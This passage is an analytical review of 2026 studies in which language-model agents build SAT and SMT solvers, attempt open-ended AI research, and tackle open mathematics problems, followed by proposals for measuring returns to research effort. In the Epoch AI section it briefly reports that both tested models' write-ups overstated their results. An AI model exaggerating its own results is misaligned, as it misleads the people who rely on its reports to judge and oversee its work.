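Gains on isolated formulas often disappeared in practical use. Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems. With their answers checked, the specialists beat the existing software on new tasks in only two systems. Both systems compare circuit designs, and in one of them the specialist could handle only half of the tasks. The specialist for CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, had beaten the competition winners by a factor of 1.5 on held-out formulas. On new programs, it took about 2.6 times as long as CBMC's usual solvers, even without answer checking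 and counting only the programs it finished.

Even a fast specialized solver is worth building only if it saves more time than it takes to build. In simulations, specializing was the best strategy for most families of formulas once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

Green and colleagues also report that a general solver built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the "SAT track" of the 2026 SAT Competition. The "SAT track" is apparently the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track overall. At a workshop alongside the competition, Fichte and others presented related work in which agents recover the original problem from a plain formula, according to SAtRes.

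### Settings, encodings and scheduling rules

Other trials let the models change less of the solver. AutoSAT (Sun et al., 2026) lets a language model rewrite up to nine heuristics in a simplified CDCL solver. The result beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but the much stronger Kissat on only four. By contrast, SATLUTION's agents, which started from Kissat and could edit whole solvers, improved on the best solvers of the time.

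In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents change only the settings of cvc5, an SMT solver. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas about numbers and other kinds of data. The agents made 4,545 proposals over about nine weeks. With a 24-second limit, the tuned solver solved more floating-point problems than any single entrant in the 2025 and 2026 SMT competitions. But the test sets included problems that the agents had used for tuning, so this result is weak evidence of how the solver would perform on new problems.

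Kortum's model treats each research attempt as an independent random draw. The attempts here were not independent, because 64% of the hypotheses that Wang and colleagues extracted from the agents' notes drew on earlier measurements. This figure does not show whether using earlier measurements made later proposals more successful.

In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), an agent wrote an SMT solver without any human-written code.

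Changing the formula can help as much as changing the solver. Sakana AI, a research company, had language models repeatedly rewrite the part of its team's entry to a 2025 programming contest that turned the problem into SAT. This made the program up to ten times faster. The team then used ideas from the new encoding in its own work, so the improvement did not come from the AI system alone.

For integer programming, *Theory-Driven Modeling and LLM-Guided Evolution for Power System Scheduling* describes a similar method for deciding which power plants to run and how much each should produce. A language model examines where the current scheduling rule fails, then revises the formula that scores the options and the formula's parameters. The paper reports substantial speed-ups over Gurobi and other solvers on realistic test problems. The comparison favours the specialized method because Gurobi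 has to accept any mixed-integer program and can prove how far a plan is from the optimum, while a scoring rule only has to find good plans for one kind of problem.

### Open-ended AI research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describes two models that had not seen the human method and had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

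GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote Green and colleagues' specialists, for about $37 each. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents writing the specialists could use decades of published methods, while Epoch AI's test required something new. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better on the same test but did not fully match it either. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the idea, although the newer models may also have been generally more capable.

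Kirgis and colleagues tested an even less defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors might prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the result fits the economic models in which extra AI researchers add little as long as there are some research tasks they can't do. Solver researchers can use a benchmark to reject a bad idea within an hour, but no such test exists for whether a research question has a satisfying answer.

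Both trials gave agents one budget per task, so neither shows how results change as the budget grows. A result of 15% could mean that the model had stopped making progress or that it needed more time.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have solved some very hard research problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about 100 years.

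This shows that a large search can reach results that people had long been unable to reach, but it provides little evidence of how the result depended on the size of the search. If the agents had the same small chance of success every hour, a single success after 88 hours would be compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average time anywhere from 29 hours to ten weeks. Even if the average were known exactly, it would apply only to 10,000 agents. The proof might have taken 1,000 agents ten times as long, or only slightly longer if most of the 10,000 duplicated each other's work. It might also have been impossible without a very large group to divide up the problem.

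The human contribution is uncertain too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents did start with a promising method, the 880,000 hours measure the effort needed to complete a proof rather than to find one from scratch.

The same difficulty arises with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work. Because his choices directed how the computing power was used, nobody can calculate the returns from computing power alone.

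Successes are also much more visible than failures. If a company spends the same amount on each of twenty problems and announces only the one it solves, the cost per solution is twenty times the announced cost. The solved problems may also have been unusually suited to the method. Refuting the exponential time hypothesis, for example, took only one working algorithm.

### Data that would give a curve

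To measure how results depend on effort, researchers would have to give the same model the same task with several budgets. They would also need to repeat each run, count the failures and test the results on new problems. Two budgets are not enough, as these hypothetical speed-ups show.

| Budget | Logarithmic returns | Power-law returns |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 2 |
| $100 | 4 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 6 | 8 |
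| $10,000 | 8 | 16 |

The two patterns are identical up to $100. Above that, each tenfold increase in the budget adds 2 to the speed-up if returns are logarithmic, and doubles the speed-up if they follow a power law. Ten runs at each of the four budgets would cost about $111,000 for one family of formulas. That is more than four times what Green and colleagues spent on language models for their whole evaluation, but small compared with the cost of experiments on leading AI systems.

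Such an experiment could also estimate separately the two parts of r, the returns to research effort in the Jones equation. To estimate λ, researchers would start different numbers of agents from the same solver and compare how fast it improves. If doubling the number of agents made the solver's speed grow 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.58. To estimate β, they would give the same number of agents an already improved solver. If the growth rate fell by a third once the solver was twice as fast, β would also be about 0.58, and r would be 1.

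In mathematics, a proof usually either succeeds or fails, so the corresponding measure is the share of problems solved. Researchers would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, limit computing power and human help, and publish the failures as well as the successes. Trying the list with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents would show how many more problems the agents solve with each tenfold increase.

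Public records could supply some of the data needed to estimate returns to AI research itself. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* reports that Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The speedrun's record lists AI systems among the contributors to four recent improvements. The speedrun measures progress in training time, which matters for AI development, but estimating returns would also require data on the working hours and computing power used in each attempt, including those that never set a record.
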